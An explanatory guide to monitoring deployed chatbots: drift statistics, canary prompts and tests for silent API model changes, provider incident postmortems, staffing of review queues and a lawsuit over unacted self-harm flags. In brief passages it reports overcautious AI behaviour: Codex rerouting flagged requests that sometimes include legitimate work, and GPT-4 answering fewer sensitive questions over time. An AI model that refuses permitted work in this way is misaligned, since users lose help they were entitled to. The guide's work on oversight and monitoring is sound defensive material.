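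| Wasserstein distance | The average distance values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other | Numerical measures in large samples, when the size of the movement matters |

Evidently AI, which makes an open-source monitoring library, suggests using statistical tests for samples of fewer than about 1,000 observations and measures of the distance between distributions for larger ones. This is sensible because tests on large samples detect even trivial changes.

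Suppose 90% of a chatbot's replies used to score below 0.05 for toxicity and 84% do now. If the gap is no larger at any other score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.06. At the 5% level, this is significant with 10,000 replies from each period (cut-off about 0.019) but not with 500 (cut-off about 0.086).

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic ignores how far scores move. If 1% of replies moved from a score of 0.1 to 0.2, the statistic would be at most 0.01, and the same would be true if they moved to 0.9. The Wasserstein distance would be 0.001 for the move to 0.2 and 0.008 for the more serious move to 0.9. It is also easy to explain because it has the same units as the measure. If every reply became 30 words longer, the distance would be 30 words.

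Microsoft uses a version of Jensen–Shannon to monitor AI features in its productivity software, according to Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*. For old shares P, new shares Q and their average M, the distance is:

JS distance = √[(½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)) / ln 2]

The measure runs from 0 to 1 and is about 0.092 for the shop's three response types. Some tools report the value before the square root is taken, about 0.008 here, so a team should check which version its alert threshold uses. Microsoft chose this measure because it is highly sensitive to categories that are common in one set of data and missing from the other.

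### Comparing texts with embeddings

Tracking response types and lengths won't reveal a change in subject or tone that nobody thought to measure. To detect such changes, teams use an embedding model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

The simplest method averages the embeddings from each of two periods and measures the distance between the averages. It can miss changes that cancel out. If some replies become much warmer in tone and others much colder, the average may barely move.

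Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole distributions. It uses a kernel, a formula that scores the similarity of two embeddings, usually from near 0 for distant pairs to 1 for identical ones:

MMD² = average similarity within old texts + average similarity within new texts − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If the similarities are 0.62 within the old texts, 0.60 within the new ones and 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.12. DataEval's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy* describes a permutation test, which shuffles the texts between the two periods to check whether chance could explain this result. MMD is useful when changes could take many forms, but its value doesn't show what has changed.

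Another method is to train a classifier to tell old texts from new ones and test it on texts it has not seen. The usual measure is ROC AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random new text a higher "new" score than a random old one. A value of 0.5 means it can't tell them apart. Evidently AI's *Embeddings drift* gives a default alarm threshold of 0.55 for samples of more than 1,000. The classifier is more useful than MMD for investigating drift because reviewers can read the texts it most confidently labels as new.

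Both methods can miss small groups of bad replies. If 2% of new replies were unmistakably different and the rest were unchanged, even an ideal classifier would reach an AUC of only 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. To reach the default alarm level, 10% of new replies would have to be different.

A drift detector has to use the same embedding model for the baseline texts and the new ones. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that safety classifiers built on embeddings typically assume the embeddings remain stable when the underlying model changes. A drift detector relies on the same assumption, so after updating the embedding model, a team should re-embed the baseline texts before comparing new texts with them.

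### Baselines, windows and seasons

A good baseline is a period of live traffic in which reviewers checked the chatbot's quality. A hand-made test set may be a poor substitute. Levit and colleagues compared one for Microsoft's Excel agent with a week of real requests. It scored 0.284 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better a match than a random reshuffle. The test set also overstated the agent's accuracy, which an LLM judge rated 4.29 out of 5 on average on the test set but 3.71 on artificial requests that matched real traffic.

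Some teams use a rolling baseline, such as the previous week, which adapts to gradual changes but can hide them. If refusals rose from 10% to 20% of replies over 20 weeks, by half a percentage point a week, each weekly PSI would be below 0.001. Comparing the last week with the original baseline gives 0.081, which is still "stable" by the rule of thumb, although refusals have doubled. Keeping both baselines makes sense, with the rolling one used to detect sudden faults and the original one to detect slow changes.

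The length of the window also affects which changes are easy to detect. Suppose a chatbot sends 1,000 replies a day and normally refuses 5% of requests. If a fault doubles that rate overnight, the daily figure jumps to 10%, a rise of more than seven times its standard error of 0.69 points. A seven-day average would rise only to 5.7% on the first day. But a lasting rise from 5% to 6% is easier to detect with the longer window, because it is only 1.5 standard errors in one day's data and 3.8 after a full week.

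Traffic also varies with the calendar. A shop should compare Mondays with earlier Mondays and December with the previous December, if it has the records. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly in banking, finance and online retail. One said the "tricky thing" about their metrics is that "they naturally go up or down." Teams often had to ask business analysts whether a holiday or sales campaign explained a shift. One team's model adapted to a temporary event during retraining and performed worse once the event was over.

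Breaking results down by group can help identify the cause of a change. A holiday may affect one country, while a technical fault often affects all of them. In one case from the focus groups, an outage in another system changed error patterns in every customer group at once, though in different ways.

Averages can also hide drift in a minority of cases. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, a chatbot's scores typically changed less over a month than scores differed between chatbots. After 25 days, however, the scores for a quarter of the presidential actions had drifted by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points for most models, and by more than 1.15 points for Mistral's.

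### False alarms from repeated testing

Suppose a team tests 20 measures every day at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Over 30 days, the team would expect about 30 false alarms.

The simplest remedy for false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* describes it as conservative. If a team tests 20 measures a day, testing each at 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 cuts the daily chance of a false alarm to about 5%. The team would still have at least one false alarm in 78% of months. To keep the monthly chance at 5%, it would have to divide by all 600 of the month's tests and use a level of about 0.00008.

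A large change is still easy to detect at this strict level. The chi-squared value needed for the shop's response types would rise from 6.0 to 18.8, far below the 518 the shop found. With the same percentages, the statistic would typically reach the stricter limit after about 360 replies instead of 120. Smaller changes would take much longer to confirm.

A team can also require the same measure to fail on two days in a row. If each day's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of false alarms on both days of a given pair is 0.25%. Tests that use a seven-day window aren't independent, because the windows for consecutive days share six days of data. One team in Leest and colleagues' focus groups acted only when several signals changed together, such as a rise in missing inputs and a shift in predictions.

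None of these methods prevents alarms about real but trivial changes, which happen constantly in a busy service. Setting a minimum size of change that triggers an alarm prevents these alarms.

### Whether drift scores predict a loss of quality

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested drift detectors on 14 changes in data that included online comments and product reviews. It counted seven of the changes as harmful because they lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. On average, a detector that used MMD raised an alarm in 94% of trials with harmful changes, but also in 83% of trials with harmless ones. It raised an alarm in every trial of one harmless change that had improved accuracy by 9.4 points.

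Their own detector briefly retrains the model to contradict its original predictions on new data while staying correct on labelled examples. This is easier when the new data are unfamiliar. The detector gave fewer false alarms on several harmless changes, but on two of them it still raised an alarm in at least 92% of trials. Nguyen and colleagues argue that no monitor that uses only inputs can track harm perfectly. Accuracy depends on how much traffic shifts towards the kinds of input the model gets wrong, while a drift score can change with any shift in traffic.

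For example, suppose the shop's chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions about parcels and 70% of questions about customs duty, and that 80% of the questions it gets are about parcels.

| New topic mix | PSI | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% parcels, 20% customs (no change) | 0 | 90.0% |
| 90% parcels, 10% customs | 0.081 | 92.5% |
| 70% parcels, 30% customs | 0.054 | 87.5% |

The change that improves accuracy has the higher drift score.

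Earlier evidence on whether drift predicts a decline in performance is mixed. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (Khaki, Aditya and colleagues, 2023) followed an Amazon classifier that recognises sentences about shopping. Over about three years of monthly data, MMD, a measure of drift, had a correlation of −0.65 with the classifier's AUC and 0.77 with its average loss, a measure of error. These correlations are strong, but drift rose and performance fell over the same years, so almost anything that grew steadily would have correlated with the decline. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) found no association between drift and performance in three datasets, but its models performed well throughout, so there was little decline to predict.

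Levit and colleagues report some of the few results on language models from a live product. They classified requests for documents along 21 dimensions, such as the user's intent, tone and subject, and compared 5,293 of these requests with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Only seven dimensions, including intent, sentiment and request length, had a stable relationship with satisfaction. Requests that showed frustration received a thumbs-down 93% of the time. A rise in frustrated messages therefore deserves more attention than a change in, say, the requested file format, although the frustration may come from an earlier failure.

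Drift is harmless when the chatbot handles the new mix of questions as well as the old one, or when its answers change in ways that don't affect users, such as a new greeting. A drift score is therefore a reason to read some of the replies that changed, but not enough evidence to withdraw a model.

### Harm without visible drift

Harm can occur without drift when the standard for a good answer changes, when harmful replies are too rare to affect the statistics, when wrong answers look just like right ones, or when the chatbot was wrong from the start.

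*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this last problem with 100-turn conversations in which models had to track budgets, stock and similar records. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns, although the questions did not get harder. The models' reasoning remained much more coherent and consistent than this fall would suggest, and repeated answers became more alike. A model that has miscounted stock can keep giving fluent answers that are consistent with its mistake.

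None of the drift detectors Şenol tried gave a reliable early warning across models. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, and some measures were complete only for GPT-4o-mini. The detectors also failed partly because a single conversation has too little data to detect any but very large drops. Pooling many conversations by turn number would make smaller drops easier to detect, but only if the measures respond to the errors.

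Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that nobody can determine a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data without assumptions about how the data changed. This is because the correct answers can change even when the mix of questions stays the same. Their method estimates accuracy as the share of predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold set on labelled data. In their tests, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but they acknowledge that it must fail on some kinds of change.

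Leest and colleagues (2026) show that a wrong assumption about why data changed can make estimates of a model's performance less accurate. They estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. One method, importance weighting, gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new data. When customers really had become less active, its average error was 0.01, compared with 0.12 from assuming that the score hadn't changed. When a database fault had made them look less active, its error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change.

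### Monitoring with few labels

A small number of human labels can remove much of the guesswork in detecting drift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposes a test that tracks a model's error rate directly. A team can run the test as often as it likes without raising the chance of a false alarm above the chosen limit, so daily testing needs no separate correction.

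Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend this test by adding cheap labels from an LLM judge. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

error rate = judge's rate on unlabelled replies + (humans' rate − judge's rate) on labelled replies

Suppose a judge marks 8% of 15,000 replies as wrong. On another 1,000 replies, human reviewers mark 12% as wrong and the judge marks 9%. The judge undercounts errors by 3 percentage points on this second set, so the corrected estimate for the first is 11%. The human labels remove the judge's average bias, and the larger set can make the estimate more precise.

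In the language model experiment, the combined method detected the decline only modestly sooner than human labels alone. At each step, the monitor received one question with a human label and 15 without. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with about 530 for human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at about 450. Part of the delay occurs because the method averages errors from the start of monitoring, so a long period of low error hides a recent rise.

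*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a way to detect a rise in errors without new labels. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the model's calibration. Labelling even 50 random replies a week would give most teams a better safeguard, though it would reveal only common faults.

Reviewers must also grade by the current rules. If they use the shop's old policy, they will mark "You have 30 days to return it" as correct. After the policy changes, the shop can regrade a few hundred old replies under the new rules. This gives it a new baseline and shows how much of any rise in errors comes from the policy change rather than the chatbot.

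## Finding out whether the model behind an API has changed

Suppose an online shop's chatbot starts refusing more questions about customs duty, although the shop hasn't changed its prompt or help articles and customers ask the same things as before. The model may have changed, but it runs on another company's machines, so the shop can't inspect it.

### How a model can change under the same name

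Each request to an API names a model, but the name is often an alias that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through several versions of its model.

The provider can also change the system around the model, for example by editing its own system prompt or tightening a safety filter. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with altered system prompts. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

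Some requests may go to a different model. In April 2026, when a request looked like a cyberattack, OpenAI's coding tool Codex rerouted it to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the company's checks occasionally flag legitimate work. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, notes that the switch shows in the model name returned with the response, so that name is worth logging.

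Companies that host models may also quantize them, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory and money. Faulty hardware or software can degrade a model's answers even when its weights are intact.

### What pinning a version fixes

Pinning means requesting a dated version, or snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", instead of an alias. It prevents planned upgrades from taking effect without notice and lets the deployer test a new version before switching. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes a "compatibility gate" that blocks the switch if the new version fails to meet written requirements, such as producing valid JSON, a common data format.

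All nine API providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered versioned model names. Only five documented names that fix a single snapshot, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. None gave outsiders a way to verify which model produced a response. Even when a user selects a fixed snapshot, the provider can still change its filters, routing and hardware.

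A model's behaviour may change even if it stays available under the same name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available to the study under the same name a year later. It still gave more money to graduates of elite universities, but the premium had shrunk by about a fifth, and the overall pattern of bias was significantly different.

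Providers had retired two of the other models and withdrawn the third from the access route Facchini used. They promised zero to six months' notice, and missed this in both cases Facchini could check. A deployer that pins a version should therefore expect to replace it at short notice and to need a new baseline when it does.

### Canary prompts

Canary prompts are a fixed set of prompts that a team sends to a live model on a schedule to see whether its answers change. The shop could proceed as follows:

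1. Choose a few hundred prompts from real traffic, remove personal details, and add examples of past failures. Borderline requests are especially useful, because almost any version will answer "Where is my parcel?"
2. Fix everything the shop controls, including the model version, system prompt, temperature and maximum length. Paste in the help articles as fixed text so that edits to them can't affect the result.
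3. Send each prompt several times, in new conversations and at different hours, since a fault may affect only some servers.
4. Store the full answers as a baseline, with the date and the model name the API returned.
5. Repeat the process every day or week and compare refusals, length, format and accuracy with the baseline.

If an LLM judge grades the answers, it should grade the old and new ones on the same day, in case the judge has changed too. The shop can also send the prompts to the whole chatbot and directly to the model. If only the chatbot's answers change, the cause is probably the shop's own software.

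*RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of prompts for which the type of outcome (such as answering, abstaining or escalating) differs between two versions. If 12 of 300 prompts switch type, the figure is 4%. This measure misses changes in content, so if both versions answer but the new one gives the wrong returns period, the prompt still counts as unchanged.

The team should also collect its baseline twice, to measure how often outcomes switch when nothing has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to opinion polls differed between its March and June versions. Running the March version twice changed 2.8% of answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%, so randomness explained only a small part of the difference.

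### How many answers to collect

Suppose the shop wants to detect a rise in refusals from 10% to 15%. It tests at the 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With p₁ = 0.10, p₂ = 0.15 and their average p̄ = 0.125, the number of answers needed in each period is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

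= (0.917 + 0.393)² / 0.05² ≈ 686

Smaller changes take far more data. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% takes about 14,750 answers per period.

The formula assumes that answers are independent, as they would be if the shop drew new prompts each time. Reusing prompts can reduce the number needed, as in paired tests for bias. If 6% of prompts switched from an answer to a refusal and 1% switched the other way, McNemar's test would need only about 220 prompts, each sent once per period.

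Repeating a few prompts many times is a poor substitute for using many different prompts. Sending 20 prompts 35 times each gives 700 answers, which may show convincingly that the model has changed on those 20 prompts but reveal little about its answers to others.

At $12 per million output tokens, 700 answers of 300 tokens each cost about $2.50, or roughly $920 a year if the set runs every day. Input tokens cost extra.

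### What the ChatGPT study showed

Chen and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2023 by comparing the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tells prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answers sensitive questions directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answers opinion polls | 97.6% | 22.1% |
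| Writes code that runs without editing | 52.0% | 10.0% |

Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model acquires mostly in its long initial training, from behaviour, which later fine-tuning can easily change. A model may still be able to do something it no longer does when given the same prompt.

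The coding result supports them. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs were correct, up from 52% for the earlier version.

The result for prime numbers is harder to interpret. The study originally tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of the model almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite", so neither could really identify primes. The revised study also included composites, yet the March version still scored 84%.

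The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only numbers with no factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. About 95% of composites in their range have a factor below 30, and many are even. A model that spotted small factors and called everything else prime would score about 97% on the revised test but only 50% on a mix of primes and Narayanan and Kapoor's composites. The 84% score is therefore weak evidence of a mathematical ability that GPT-4 later lost.

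Narayanan and Kapoor agree that changed behaviour can break a product. A shop whose software runs code written by the model has a serious problem if the model suddenly starts adding extra marks to that code, even if the code has otherwise improved. The distinction between changed behaviour and lost capability matters mainly for the repair. If the capability is still there, a new prompt or a small change to the software may be enough.

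### Model equality testing

Monitoring with canary prompts usually tracks a few chosen measures. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. One set comes from the API and the other from a reference, which may be the original weights of an open model or the same API at an earlier date.

Their test applies maximum mean discrepancy to the answers themselves instead of to embeddings, and measures similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. For example, if each word is one token, "Your refund takes five days" and "Your refund takes ten days" match in four of five positions. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text.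 It was much weaker at detecting a move from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, a mild form of compression.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) for Meta's Llama models. Eleven, or 35%, differed from the weights Meta had released. At the 1% significance level they used, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result. Each test cost less than $1. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine hosts tested, and its endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication.

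A host's outputs can follow a different distribution without being worse. Across pairs of hosts, the size of the difference correlated only moderately with the gap in coding accuracy. But some differences were as large as those between Llama and an entirely different model.

Passing the test does not prove that the model is genuine either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that a pass covers only the prompts tested. The paper applied the test to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers that differed from the official model's.

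### Cheaper ways to detect any change

Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token, and record these log probabilities. The values fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, because other users' requests and the choice of machine affect the arithmetic. The method therefore averages many readings for each token and compares the averages from two periods. If the averages for two tokens moved from −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.58 and −1.10, the average absolute difference would be 0.09. A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain that difference.

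This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Over more than four months in 2025, the researchers checked 189 live endpoints every hour and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which suggests that some providers keep their versions stable. When they asked four other providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details.

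Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, does not need them. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied. At low temperatures, the output for these prompts is very sensitive to small changes in the model. If a change puts one token ahead by 0.01 in the model's internal scores, that token becomes about 1.01 times (e^0.01) as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, but about 22,000 times (e^10) as likely at a temperature of 0.001.

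The researchers find border inputs by sending very short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. Later checks use five of these prompts, again three times each. A single prompt would not be enough because, if its two answers were equally likely, all three samples would agree in a quarter of checks (2 × 0.5³), which would look like a change even if the model were the same.

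The table compares how well the methods detect small, deliberate changes to open models. The result for border inputs comes from a larger set of models, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Method | Yearly cost of hourly checks | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model equality testing | $146 | 0.67 |
| Border inputs | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |

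In 23 days of live monitoring, border inputs revealed lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters.

Neither method shows what changed or whether users would notice, and a harmless software update can trigger both. They work best as hourly checks that prompt the team to run its full set of canaries when they detect a change.

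### Anthropic's faults in 2025

In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | From 4 September | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long prompts |
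| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers, and some code had obvious errors |
| Compiler bug | 26 August | 4 to 12 September | The model sometimes ignored the most probable next token |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. A conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so some users had a much worse experience than others. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in the status notice *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found the causes.

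Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and tried changes on small groups first. It says its evaluations were too noisy and missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routing change.

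A deployer's canaries might have missed the routing error too. If misrouting raised the rate of bad answers from 10% to 20%, and 16% of requests were misrouted, the overall rate would rise only to 11.6%. Detecting that rise would take about 5,900 answers per period, or over two million if only 0.8% of requests were misrouted. The stray characters would have been much easier to catch, because a simple program can look for Thai script in English answers.

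Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also promised to run quality checks continuously on its live systems and to build tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy.

### Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed in spring 2026, but this time the faults were in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort to make it faster. On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug instead cleared it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, which made the code Claude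 wrote worse.

Anthropic had tested the new instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. In a later, broader set of evaluations, scores on one fell by 3%. The company reversed the change on 20 April, after it had dealt with the other two. It now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to introduce risky changes gradually and have more staff use the same version as customers.

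The API was unaffected throughout, so canary prompts sent directly to the model would not have revealed the faults. To detect the forgetfulness, a test would have had to leave a Claude Code session idle for more than an hour and then continue it. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the faults because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

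## Acting on alerts: human review, escalation and legal duties

An alert helps users only if someone acts on it. A deployer can make this more likely by deciding in advance who will respond to each kind of alert and what they are allowed to do.

### From a flag to an outcome

Suppose an online shop's chatbot tells customers they have 30 days to return a coat, although the shop has cut the period to 14. A guardrail can stop such a reply before customers see it. Once they have seen it, the shop has to choose among slower remedies.

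| Action | When it suits | What the shop needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Block or replace the reply | The check is confident and the customer hasn't seen the reply | A preset message or a way to retry |
| Send it to a reviewer | The score is middling, or the verdict depends on context | The full trace and a written policy |
| Roll back the prompt or model | The problem began after a change | The previous version, still in working order |
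| Notify users | People may act on a false or harmful answer | Traces that link replies to contact details |
| Report to an authority | A law requires it | A record of when staff learned of the problem and what they did |

Actions that are easy to undo need less evidence. Restoring last week's system prompt takes minutes, so an engineer can do it on reasonable suspicion and investigate afterwards. Emailing 5,000 customers to correct an answer needs more care, because a mistaken correction would confuse people who had received good advice. In the coat example, the shop could search its traces for "30 days", have someone read the matches, and write only to the customers who received the wrong answer.

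Rolling back can't reverse a change that the provider made behind the API, and the provider may have retired the older model. Undoing a change can also bring back whatever fault it had fixed.

### Who should act, and how fast

No standard sets response times for these alerts. The ones below are reasonable starting points for a medium-sized service.

| Signal | Who acts first | How fast | Evidence needed |
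|---|---|---|---|
| One severe output, such as encouragement of self-harm | A reviewer on call, with authority to suspend the chatbot | Within an hour, day or night | The reply and the conversation around it |
| A rising toxicity rate | The engineer on duty | The same day | A labelled sample of new flags, and a check that the classifier hasn't changed |
| A gap between groups | The product's owner, with an analyst and a lawyer | First findings within two weeks | Both groups' rates with a confidence interval, adjusted for topic, and a paired test |
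| Drift | The engineer who maintains the chatbot | Within a few days | Canary results and a reading of the replies that changed |

A single severe reply justifies action without statistical evidence. The reviewer should look after the affected user first, then search for similar replies to other users.

A gap between groups takes longer to confirm, and a hasty fix can do more harm. If a team made the chatbot less cautious with Spanish speakers because it refused them more often, the chatbot might also give more harmful answers in Spanish. But teams easily put off slow problems to deal with urgent ones, so this kind of alert needs a named owner and a deadline more than the others do. Drift often needs no fix, but the engineer should still write down why, because the same alert will probably return.

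### Staffing the review queue

In the earlier threshold example, a classifier flagged 10,890 of a million replies, and only 900 of the flagged replies were harmful. Suppose a service gets that many flags every day. At two minutes each, reading them all would take 363 hours. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on flags can read 180, so the service would need 61 reviewers on duty. To cover seven days a week with each person working five, it would have to employ about 85.

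Ranking the flags by score makes the work much easier to manage. The table divides them using the same classifier's results at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Score | Flags | Harmful | Reviewers read | Hours | Harmful replies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 800 | 500 | All | 27 | 500 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1,950 | 250 | All | 65 | 250 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 8,140 | 150 | 400 at random | 13 | About 7 |
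| Total | 10,890 | 900 | 3,150 | 105 | About 757 |

Eighteen reviewers on duty could do this, and they would find 84% of the harmful replies that were flagged. Finding one harmful reply takes about 3 minutes of reading in the top band, 16 in the middle band and 109 in the bottom band. One day's random sample from the bottom band is too small to measure that day's rate of harmful replies well, but a week's sample of 2,800 replies would be enough to estimate that the band contains roughly 110 to 190 harmful replies a day.

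An LLM judge could find most of the harmful replies left in the bottom band. At $5 per 1,000 replies, running it on all 8,140 would cost about $41 a day. If it caught 95% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, reviewers would read 542 replies from that band instead of 400 and find about 142 harmful ones instead of seven. This estimate is probably optimistic, because LLM judges often misclassify the same text that classifiers do. The team should keep reading a small random sample of the replies the judge doesn't flag.

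Sorting the review queue by score alone works poorly, because many classifiers' scores measure confidence rather than severity. A possible suicide threat with a score of 0.55 should come before an insult with a score of 0.95. The team can sort flags by category first, then by score within each category. It can also group flags from the same conversation, which saves time and lets one reviewer see whether the situation is getting worse.

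### Disagreement, fatigue and harm to reviewers

Reviewers often disagree about what is toxic. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon et al., 2021) found that a toxicity classifier's ROC AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when it was scored against individual annotators' stable opinions instead of the majority vote. A majority vote makes labels look more certain than people are, and when a single reviewer judges a borderline reply, the decision may depend on who that reviewer is.

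Having two people independently read a random 5% of the queue would take the service described above about five hours a day. It would show which categories need a clearer rule or another example in the policy. For severe cases, a senior reviewer should settle any disagreement, and until then the team should assume the more serious judgment is right.

The best evidence on alert fatigue comes from medicine. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians' acceptance of reminders in a clinic's software fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. Rare targets are also easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

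The bottom band, where fewer than 2% of flagged replies are harmful, has the same problem, although neither experiment involved people reading chatbot replies. One safeguard is to slip replies with known verdicts into the queue and measure how many of the harmful ones reviewers catch. Another is to retire any alert that has led to no action for several months, unless it covers something rare and severe.

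Reading harmful text can also damage people's mental health. For a 2023 investigation in *TIME*, Perrigo interviewed four Kenyan workers who had labelled text for OpenAI's toxicity filter through the contractor Sama. They reported reading 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, including graphic descriptions of sexual abuse, and all four said the work had mentally scarred them. Sama said the workload was 70 passages. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. These accounts can't show how common such harm is, because they come from people who report being harmed, but they are serious enough to justify precautions.

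Ranking the queue saves hours, but reviewers who work from the top see many more harmful replies. A reviewer who reads 180 randomly chosen flags a day sees about 15 harmful replies, compared with about 112 if all the flags come from the top band. Dividing each band evenly among the 18 reviewers lowers this to around 42 each. Employers can also limit daily hours on the worst categories, let people opt out of subjects that affect them personally, and provide counselling that doesn't report to managers. Reviewers have to read a text to judge it, so it can't be blurred the way a disturbing image can. Showing only the flagged passage at first, with the rest available on request, reduces exposure when the passage is enough to decide.

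### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known lawsuit about flags that allegedly led to no intervention concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, on the 26th. Their *First Amended Complaint*, written by the law firm Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image he sent to ChatGPT. It says the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also alleges that flagged messages increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

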